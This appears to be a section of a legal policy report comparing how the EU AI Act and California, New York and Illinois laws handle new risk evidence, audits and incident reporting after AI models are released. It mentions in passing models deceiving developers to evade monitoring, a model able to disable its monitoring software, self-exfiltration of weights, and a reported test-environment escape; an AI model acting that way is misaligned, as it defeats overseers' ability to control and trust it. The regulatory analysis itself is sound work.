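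Information may also have to pass through several companies. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that these supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's roles suggest. If the hospital firm buys access through a cloud company that resells the model, the model's provider may not know that the firm exists.

### Complaints to the AI Office

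A firm that believes its supplier has broken these rules can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). The AI Office opened a channel for this on 31 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the channel covers alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so the firm could complain about a poor risk assessment as well as missing documents.

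To complain to the Commission, the firm must complete and sign a form, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the complaint. It can write in any official EU language, and the Commission encourages it to attach evidence. The Commission treats complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones, which may deter a firm that depends on a single supplier. The separate whistleblower tool allows anonymity, but it is for individuals with a professional connection to a provider or deployer.

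The complaint channel is little use to a firm that has not yet discovered the problem, because it carries information from the firm to the AI Office. Nothing in the procedure requires the AI Office to warn firms when a provider reports a new risk. A hospital that only uses the software cannot complain through the channel because it is a deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to the wider public but excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The hospital would have to persuade the software firm to complain on its behalf, or write to the AI Office informally.

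### Companies in the United States

The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not appear to entitle companies that build on a model to any information beyond what the public receives. A hospital software firm in Chicago can read a developer's safety framework and transparency reports, but it has no statutory right to the equivalent of Annex XII or to an answer within 14 days. It also can't see confidential reports made to state officials.

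The public documents also focus on catastrophic risk. An unauthorised blood test is far below that threshold, so a developer could describe its catastrophic risks accurately without mentioning the October finding. The firm's best protection is its contract. A firm that also sells its software in the EU could use its rights under Article 53 to get the information there.

### Should providers have to notify downstream companies?

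The main argument for a duty to notify firms that build on a model is that they can prevent the harm. The model's provider knows that the failure rate has risen tenfold, but not that a hospital has connected the model to its ordering system. The firm knows about the connection and could switch it off within an hour. A short message would tell the firm about the failure rate, and sending it would take little effort if the provider already has its customers' contact details. EU law takes this approach to medical devices. A manufacturer that corrects a dangerous fault in devices already in use must alert the affected hospitals without delay.

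Providers could reply that they find new faults constantly. A company that runs thousands of tests a month might have to send so many notices that its customers stopped reading them. Early results are often wrong, and a mistaken warning could lead a hospital to switch off software that was helping patients. If a notice leaked and described a new way to get round a model's safeguards, attackers might use it before the provider had a fix. A company that must announce every bad result also has a reason to run fewer tests.

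These are good objections to a duty to report every finding, but a narrower duty would avoid most of them. It could require the provider to notify downstream companies only when it has confirmed that something it told them, or told the AI Office, is no longer true in a way that could matter to their products. The notice could describe the behaviour, the conditions in which it occurs and any precautions, but leave out the method. If even that would help attackers, the provider could delay the notice until it had added a safeguard. The incentive to test less would remain, but signatories already have to test and monitor their models, and the AI Office can enforce those duties.

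Such a duty should not depend on whether the provider has to update its Model Report. That requirement concerns systemic risk, and a fault can be serious for a hospital without posing a systemic risk. After the October tests, the provider might reasonably conclude that the systemic risk is still acceptable, while the hospital firm, given the same figures, would disconnect the ordering system immediately.

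## What does California require after a model is released?

SB 53 directly covers three of the four triggers: a change to the model, a harmful event and a scheduled date. The statute itself does not require a developer to reassess an unchanged model when new evidence of risk appears. However, a large developer must follow its own safety framework, which may commit it to acting on such evidence. A ban on misleading statements also limits what a developer can keep claiming once it knows its assessment was wrong.

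Suppose the company in the biological-weapons example is a large frontier developer whose January model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a model's transparency report before or at deployment. Besides basic facts such as the release date, the report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's types of output and any general restrictions on use, according to the enacted text that AGORA reproduces. A large frontier developer must also summarise:

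- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model.

The developer can include all this in a longer document, such as the system card that companies often publish with a new model. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

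In the example, the company's transparency report of 12 January stated that the model gave novices no useful help with making a biological weapon. SB 53 does not require the company to correct that report when the university study appears in September. Elsewhere, the statute does provide for later changes, since developers must publish material changes to their frameworks and may amend an incident report when they learn more. A court would therefore find it hard to read into the rules on transparency reports an unwritten duty to correct them.

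The company's model does not become a *new* model when the company signs up a customer, although the university group might argue that the company is deploying it again, since deploying means making a model available to a third party. Because new customers don't make a model new, a model released in 2025 needs no transparency report unless its developer substantially modifies it.

SB 53 also contains an instruction to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. This helps the group less than it might seem, because the legislature's findings link monitoring after release to incident reports and do not mention updated transparency reports.

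### The framework and its yearly review

A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the response to critical safety incidents. Reassessing a released model is not one of the ten. The closest topic is how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company.

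The framework must also explain how the developer will revisit and update it, including "any criteria that trigger updates". These criteria concern updates to the framework itself, so a developer can comply without naming any evidence that would make it reassess a particular model.

SB 53 requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the company finished its review in August 2026, it could wait until August 2027 for the next one, even though the university study came out in September. The EU's Code of Practice would require an earlier review if the study gave the company reasonable grounds to doubt its framework, but SB 53 would not.

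If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule also covers changes that weaken the framework, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. The developer does not have to publish the results of a review that leads to no material change.

The legislature does not appear to have amended these rules by May 2026, when Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) still listed only the 2025 act as the section's source.

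### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Developers would define and publish their own safety protocols, "and then they will have to follow them", according to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that reviewed California's bill (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). Failure to comply with the framework is itself a violation, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty for it.

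Suppose the company's framework contains this promise: "We will repeat our biological tests within 60 days of receiving credible evidence that a released model exceeds a threshold." The company's safety team reads the university study on 7 September, so if the evidence is credible, the tests are due by 6 November. The company would break state law by missing that deadline, even though the legislature did not set it.

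Suppose the framework instead reads, "We may revisit our assessments where appropriate." The company could ignore the study without clearly breaking this promise. Both versions could satisfy the statute, because it does not require a promise to reassess released models.

Precise promises therefore expose a developer to more legal risk than vague ones. A careful lawyer might advise the developer to remove deadlines, replace "will" with "may", and leave the most demanding procedures in internal documents. SB 53 does little to prevent this. According to a September 2025 California Legislature committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

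Developers also have reasons to keep their promises precise. A vague framework may worry customers, and companies that signed the EU's Code need detailed procedures anyway. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued that without such a law, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. On that view, binding frameworks protect the more careful companies because competitors cannot quietly break their commitments. A competitor can still drop a commitment if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

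### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A public allegation against OpenAI in February 2026 shows that compliance with California's law can depend on the wording of a developer's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and its framework requires special safeguards for models with that rating, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

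OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework requires these safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had not shown such autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

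The allegation concerned a decision made at release, but the same disagreement could arise over later evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and used tests it considered reasonable substitutes. If outside researchers later showed that the model could work alone for long periods, OpenAI's own interpretation would seem to call for the extra safeguards. Whether OpenAI would have to add them to a model already on sale would depend on how its framework treats released models.

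The 30-day rule did not require OpenAI to publish a new version of its framework if the clarification only explained what the framework already meant. But if the clarification narrowed the duty, it was arguably a material modification that OpenAI had to publish in the framework itself, with a justification. Otherwise, a company could change its commitments through the safety reports for individual models.

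### Can an outdated claim break the law?

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it handles those risks. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Neither ban applies to good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The January report is still on the company's website after the university study. The company could argue that it made the statement once, in January, and believed it then. The exception depends on whether a statement "was made" in good faith, which seems to refer to when it was published. On this reading, later evidence cannot make an honest mistake a violation.

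The attorney general could reply that a company keeps making a statement for as long as it offers that statement to new readers. A customer who opens the report in October will take it as the company's current view of a model that is still on sale. The instruction to interpret the statute liberally supports this argument, but the text does not settle the matter. Securities law raises a similar question, and US courts have disagreed about whether a company must update a statement that was true when it was made.

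Whether the claim is false or misleading also depends on its wording. The statement "The model gives novices no useful help" was false even in January, because the model already had the ability that the university group later found. The company would have to rely on the exception, and weak tests might make its belief unreasonable. The statement "In our tests, the model gave novices no useful help" is still literally true, but it could mislead readers if the company now knows the tests were inadequate.

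The company is in a much worse position if it repeats the claim. Suppose its own quick test on 11 September confirms the university's result, but a sales brochure in October still says the model is of no use to novices. The brochure is a new statement, and the company could hardly call it honest or reasonable.

The safest response would be to add a dated correction to the January report. But the ban doesn't require the company to announce what it has learned. The company could perhaps delete the old claim without comment, since the statute doesn't specify how long a transparency report must stay online. People who had already relied on the claim would then not learn that it was wrong.

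### Summaries of risks from internal use

Large developers must normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally every three months. A developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The statute doesn't set a maximum interval or require the office to approve the choice.

These summaries can contain evidence about released models, because companies often use the models they sell. Suppose the company's engineers use the January model to maintain its security systems, and an October assessment finds that the model could disable the software that monitors it, creating a catastrophic risk. The company would have to include this in its next summary. The same weakness might matter to customers, but SB 53 does not require the company or the office to tell them. The university's finding would not have to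 appear in a summary, because it concerns misuse by outsiders.

The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. Business groups still objected that quarterly reporting was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. Confidentiality is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but it prevents outside researchers from comparing the summaries with the company's public claims.

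### What employees can report

Evidence can also reach the state through an employee. Suppose a tester at the company confirms the university's result, and her managers tell her to drop the matter. If her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, SB 53 bars the company from using a contract to stop her from reporting certain concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, and from retaliating if she does.

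She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers. If the company promised in its framework to run new tests within 60 days, refusing to run them could be a violation. If it made no such promise, she would probably have to rely on the danger itself, which may be harder to establish from one test result.

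A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. It must send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who used the channel. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If the company repeats a safety claim after its directors have read the tester's report, they will find it difficult to defend the claim as an honest mistake.

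SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes them as including contractors. Outside testers and auditors therefore lack protection under the bill, according to a September 2025 California Legislature analysis. Employees whose roles are not covered can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53.

The attorney general can pass an employee's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not require anyone who receives the report to warn the model's users or ask the company to repeat its tests.

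### What the legislature removed

California came close to adopting a duty that would have covered the university study. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have prohibited developers from making a covered model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The ban would have had no end date, so new evidence after release could have made it unlawful to keep offering the model.

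The bill also required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards and the model's capabilities every year. While the model remained in use, a senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general assessing the harms the model might cause. In the example, the company would have had to address the study in its next statement, in early 2027.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the passages quoted in the legislature's later analyses, he objected to regulating models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and he did not single out the yearly reassessment. SB 53, which the same senator introduced the following year, left out the yearly reassessment and became narrower still before it passed. The middle column below combines the version of SB 53 that a legislative committee considered in July 2025 with the audit requirement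 that the committee added.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Developer must publish its reasons for deploying a model that poses a catastrophic risk | No equivalent rule |
| Yearly reassessment of released models | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Detail in the safety policy | Enough for a third party to check compliance | "Specific detail" | A description of the developer's approach |
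| Substantial modification | No separate rule | Policy must explain when it leads to further assessments and a new report | Framework must explain when it leads to new disclosures |
| Assessments of internal use | Required before most uses | Published | Summarised confidentially for the state |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | Not required |

California's current law requires less detail than SB 1047 would have, which makes it easier for developers to make vague promises. SB 1047 would have required protocols specific enough for an outsider to easily check whether the developer had followed them. "We may revisit our assessments where appropriate" would probably not have met that standard.

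The July version of SB 53 would also have required a developer to disclose the limitations of its assessments when it deployed a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Those limitations might include testing with weak prompts and no tools. But the company in the example believed in January that its model was safe, so it might not have had to disclose these limitations.

It is harder to discover that a company has broken a promise now that the audit requirement is gone. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, warns that without robust third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. A skipped retest would be easy to miss, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has repeated its private tests.

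### Newer laws and proposals

Newsom signed two more AI bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 proposed having private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Bills often change before they pass, so what the signed laws require for released models may differ from these versions.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development and monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and evaluate new models. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

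Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could burden smaller competitors but might be necessary. The proposal would address risks that appear before release, so it would not affect the university study.

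## What do New York and Illinois add?

New York's and Illinois's laws repeat most of California's and share its main gap, which is that they don't require a developer to reassess an unchanged model when new evidence of risk appears. But New York lets a regulator write further rules, and Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year.

### What New York's amendment removed

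Many descriptions of the RAISE Act are out of date because New York replaced nearly all of its text three months after the governor signed it. A New York governor can sign a bill in return for later changes, which are made through a *chapter amendment*. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. She and Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, settled on a version that uses much of California's wording and keeps some parts of the original.

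Both versions of New York's RAISE Act require a yearly review. The original version required developers to review their safety protocols to address changes in their models' capabilities or in industry best practices, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended version requires developers to review their framework and update it "as appropriate", but doesn't specify what the review must consider.

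That difference would have mattered after the university study. The company could have argued that its model's capabilities had not changed. But if other developers routinely tested their models with tools, the company would have had to address that practice in its review and could hardly have kept a protocol that allowed weaker tests. It can now complete its yearly review without considering changes in capabilities or other developers' practices.

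The first version also barred a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes a model committed largely by itself. It is unclear how far this ban would have applied to a model already on sale. If giving a new customer access counted as deployment, the company would have had to stop signing up new customers once its own test confirmed the university's result. If only the first release counted, the ban would not have stopped the company from signing them up, because the model had already been released.

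The amendment replaced the ban with California's transparency report requirement. A developer can now publish an assessment that finds a serious catastrophic risk and release the model anyway, unless its own framework forbids this. However, the new text also covers smaller harms, because its threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

New York also dropped a rule on test records. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* notes that developers would have had to record their tests, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They would have had to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. In the example, the records would have shown at once that the company used weak prompts and no tools.

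The first version of the Act also covered distilled models if the computation cost more than $5 million. The amended Act covers them only if they pass 10^26 operations themselves, so evidence that a small model has picked up a dangerous ability from a larger one triggers no duty below that threshold.

### What New York requires now

New York's duties to review and republish the framework and to issue transparency reports match California's, with one difference in wording. The final text from the New York State Senate requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, while California's law requires the developer to describe how it approaches them. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats the two framework rules as the same, but the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents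 the requirement for detail as one of New York's improvements.

The state could cite the extra words against a developer whose framework promises only to "revisit our assessments where appropriate". But New York's list of topics, like California's, does not include reassessing released models, so a developer could describe its pre-release decisions in great detail and write nothing about what it does after release.

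New York is stricter than California about summaries of risk from internal use, because the regulator must approve any departure from the three-month schedule. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

The regulator may pass these summaries to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them through an existing platform for financial regulators. Other states could then learn of a risk that a developer had reported only to New York.

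New York's Act lacks California's protections for employees who report risks. MultiState reports that an earlier amendment had removed such protections, and that Bores's office believed state labour law covered most or all of the same conduct. A tester who wanted to report a suppressed result would have to rely on that general law.

New York adds a *disclosure statement*. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. It identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The developer must renew it every two years, and sooner if the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. The state has already opened an online portal for these filings, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported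 that registration would begin in November.

Nothing on this list concerns risk, so the university study would not make a statement out of date. However, the statement must also contain any other information the regulator requires. If the regulator required the date and result of the latest risk assessment of each model on sale, a developer would have to file again when a result was materially different, but would still not have to run the assessment.

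### What New York's regulator could add

The statements and summaries go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York. Large developers pay DIGIT's costs. DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed", and may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would make models safer or developers more transparent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency has no comparably broad power.

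DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules by late November 2026. National Law Review's guide from that time describes the portal and the filing guidance but doesn't mention a draft rule. Davis Polk (2026) notes that any rule would first have to go through public notice and comment, so developers will probably have only the statute and the guidance to work from when they start complying in January.

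DIGIT could probably clarify "substantially modified" by rule. But New York, like California, leaves each large developer to describe its own test, so a developer could argue that a single official definition would take away a decision the legislature gave to companies. DIGIT would be less open to that argument if it set minimum factors, for example by requiring developers to always consider new tools and the removal of safeguards. It could more easily define the term for smaller frontier developers, who do not have to describe a test.

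Requiring reassessment would be harder. The agency's specific power to go beyond the Act covers reporting and publishing information, not ordering repeat biological tests. Opponents would also point out that the legislature repealed a ban on unreasonably risky deployments and a review tied to capabilities. New York courts can strike down agency rules that make policy the legislature did not authorise.

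DIGIT could get close to the same result with a reporting rule. For example, it could require a developer to report credible evidence that contradicts a published risk summary within 30 days of receiving it, and to explain whether the summary still holds. The Act's findings support such a rule because they call for disclosures that give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". The company in the example could formally comply by reporting that it had not checked the university's result, but few companies would want to admit that to a regulator in writing.

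Illinois's emergency management agency administers SB 315. It has a similar say over the contents of the disclosure statement, which developers there must renew every year, but it has no general power to make rules.

### Views of New York's amendment

In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the first version of the Act "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection has some merit, because that version did not quantify an "unreasonable" risk, so a developer could not have known in advance how much evidence would make a release unlawful.

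Others attribute the change to pressure from companies. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. Wiley's lawyers, by contrast, object that even the amended Act creates "another unique state standard", in tension with federal efforts to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

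The compromise still goes beyond California's law, as supporters argue in the Senate press release, chiefly because of the new office and its power to make rules. But the office's value for released models depends on rules that nobody has written. In exchange, New York gave up the ban, the capability-based review and the test records, each of which could have made it harder for a company to ignore the university study.

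### What the Illinois auditor checks

RAISE as first introduced would have required outside audits, but New York's legislature, like California's, dropped the requirement. Illinois adopted it with little opposition. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, and support from AI companies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from trusting developers' own documents to verifying them independently.

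The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result.

DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as covering the section of the law on frontier AI frameworks. Despite its title, that section also contains the rules on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements in the Illinois General Assembly's text. The auditor must check compliance with the whole section, so the audit includes claims about released models. Illinois required no transparency report for a model released before 2027, but the auditor can still examine what the company has said about the model's catastrophic risks since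 the law took effect.

The auditor's job is to compare the company's conduct with the law and with the company's own framework, using whatever internal material is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor does not have to test any model. The company can insist that the auditor read sensitive files on company premises and take no copies. The final report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail.

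### How an audit could expose an outdated assessment

Suppose the university study appears on 7 September 2028 instead of in 2026, and the company's framework promises new biological tests within 60 days of credible evidence. The company misses the 6 November deadline. In March 2029, an auditor asks for the results, finds that the company ran no tests, and records a material deviation. If the company receives the audit report on 31 May, it has until 30 June to publish it, nearly ten months after the study appeared.

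The delay could easily be longer. The Act requires a yearly audit but sets no deadline for finishing it. If the auditor had completed the previous audit just before the study came out, the next one might not cover the study for a year. The auditor has no duty to alert officials before the report is ready and cannot order the company to repeat its tests.

If the framework promised to revisit assessments only "where appropriate", the auditor might find no deviation from it. The auditor might still discover that the company's own tests had confirmed the study while its website continued to call the model harmless, which could breach the ban on misleading statements. When reviewing internal controls, the auditor might also find that nobody at the company was responsible for following outside research.

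The prospect of an audit may affect a company more than the audit's findings do. A safety team has a stronger case for running scheduled tests on time if it knows an outsider will ask for the results. But expecting an audit also gives the company's lawyers another reason to keep deadlines out of the framework.

### Who sees the audit report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and security details. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the officials hold from public-records requests, so the legislature apparently expected that they might sometimes obtain one, though how they would do so is not explained in the Act. In the EU, by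 contrast, a signatory must normally give the AI Office its Model Report without redactions.

Illinois also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, so that claims about models are easier to verify. Researchers could use software to collect these summaries and detect when a company changes or deletes one without announcing it.

### The three states compared

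The table shows the interval and the recipient for each trigger that affects a large frontier developer.

| Trigger | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or substantially modified model | Transparency report by release; public | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Yearly framework review | Material changes within 30 days; public | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Assessment of risk from internal use | Summary every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; Office of Emergency Services | Every three months unless DIGIT agrees otherwise; DIGIT | Every three months unless the emergency management agency agrees otherwise; that agency |
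| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years and after material changes; DIGIT | Yearly and after material changes; emergency management agency |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028; public, emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days; Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours; DIGIT | 72 hours; emergency management agency and attorney general |
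| New evidence about an unchanged model | None, unless the framework promises action | Same | Same, from 2028 |

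## When must an incident be reported, and how fast?

Most deadlines of days or hours apply to incidents, which are events that have already happened, such as an attack in which someone used a model. The university study is a finding about what could happen. After such a finding, the company has no fixed deadline for reassessing its model unless the company's own framework sets one. If a user then kills someone with the model's help, a company that has signed the Code must tell the AI Office within ten days.

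### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act's definition of a *serious incident*, in Article 3(49) as adopted in 2024, is about AI systems. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

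- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Measure 9.3 of the Code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for the first report. A signatory has two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for the other harms. Only "exceptional circumstances" excuse a late report. The deadlines are probably in calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere.

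The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. Suppose a water utility's pumps fail permanently on 3 May, and on 20 May the utility sends the signatory logs showing that the model gave the commands that caused the failure. The first report is due by 22 May.

A provider must report even if it only suspects a causal link between its model and the harm "with reasonable likelihood". That suspicion should also start the deadline, although a provider might argue that it is not yet *aware* of its model's involvement. Otherwise, it could investigate for months before any deadline began, which would defeat the purpose of including suspicion.

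The five-day category is broader than the Act's definition because it includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, whether an outsider takes them or the model copies itself out of secure storage. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations, so a signatory might claim that a theft that harmed nobody is not a serious incident. This argument is weak for a signatory, which has accepted a timetable that expressly lists such thefts. A company that has not signed the Code could make it more easily, although the loss of the weights might itself count as serious harm to property.

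Little official guidance covers how to apply these terms to models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, whose providers report under Article 73. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* suggests that companies subject to both reporting duties use the draft guidance as a reference point and align their reporting where they can.

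### What the EU reports must contain

The first report must contain seven things, as far as the provider knows them:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what material is available on the model's part in it
- what the provider has done or plans to do in response
- anything the provider recommends that the authorities do.

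Two days is a short time to collect all this, so the provider may leave gaps if it identifies them in the report. It may redact only what other EU law requires it to redact.

Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an updated report at least every four weeks, adding two further items as they become available: a root cause analysis and any related pattern from its monitoring, such as a series of near misses. The root cause analysis describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

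Under the Code, an incident is *resolved* once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so paying for the damage is not enough. The provider is the first to judge whether it has done enough, and it has some reason to decide early that it has, because the four-weekly reports then stop. The Code sets no limit on how long an incident can stay unresolved.

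If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the provider can cover them in one set of reports but must meet the first incident's deadlines. It must keep its records for at least five years. One of the Code's recitals says that companies need to start recording relevant information before an incident happens, since they may have lost or overwritten it by the time they hear of one.

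### Near misses

Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. In the earlier example of the man arrested before he could release a pathogen, the Code does not require an incident report. The AI Office would learn of the arrest from the updated Model Report if the provider had to reassess the model, or from a later incident report that mentioned the arrest as part of a pattern.

The timetable seems weak on near misses. The AI Office might hear about a serious but isolated injury within 15 days, yet wait months to hear about a narrowly avoided biological attack. Requiring reports of every near miss would produce many reports of little value, but the drafters could have set a deadline for near misses that might have killed many people.

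### Critical safety incidents in the United States

The state laws cover fewer events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
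4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Every kind of incident except deception requires harm. The first and third kinds require physical injury to at least one person, while for the second, damage to property can be enough. A developer would probably argue that a catastrophic risk has *materialised* only when the harm passes the statute's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Smaller harm from the same kind of event might also count, but that reading fits the definition less well.

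Under California's SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not a reportable incident if it has not yet hurt anyone, although it may be the best warning the state could get. The law's chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader definition, which also covers thefts that cause damage to or loss of property. An employee whose job is to prevent such thefts can be protected when she reports a danger, even though her employer may not have to report the theft itself.

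The categories also fit poorly with the legislature's explanation of the duty. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But discovering such a capability is not itself an incident, so a developer does not have to report it until someone gets hurt or the model deceives its developer.

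### 15 days, 72 hours and 24 hours

In California, every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. This requirement was unchanged in May 2026, according to Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

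The 24-hour rule applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses the danger. Suppose a company finds in its logs that a customer is days away from releasing a pathogen. Nobody has been hurt and no model has deceived its developer, so none of the four events that count as critical safety incidents has occurred, and SB 53 does not clearly require the company to call the police. Almost any company would call them anyway, and other laws may require it to.

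New York uses the same four categories and 24-hour rule, but its ordinary limit is 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Because the law counts in hours, a developer that learns of an incident at 6 p.m. on a Friday must report it by 6 p.m. on Monday.

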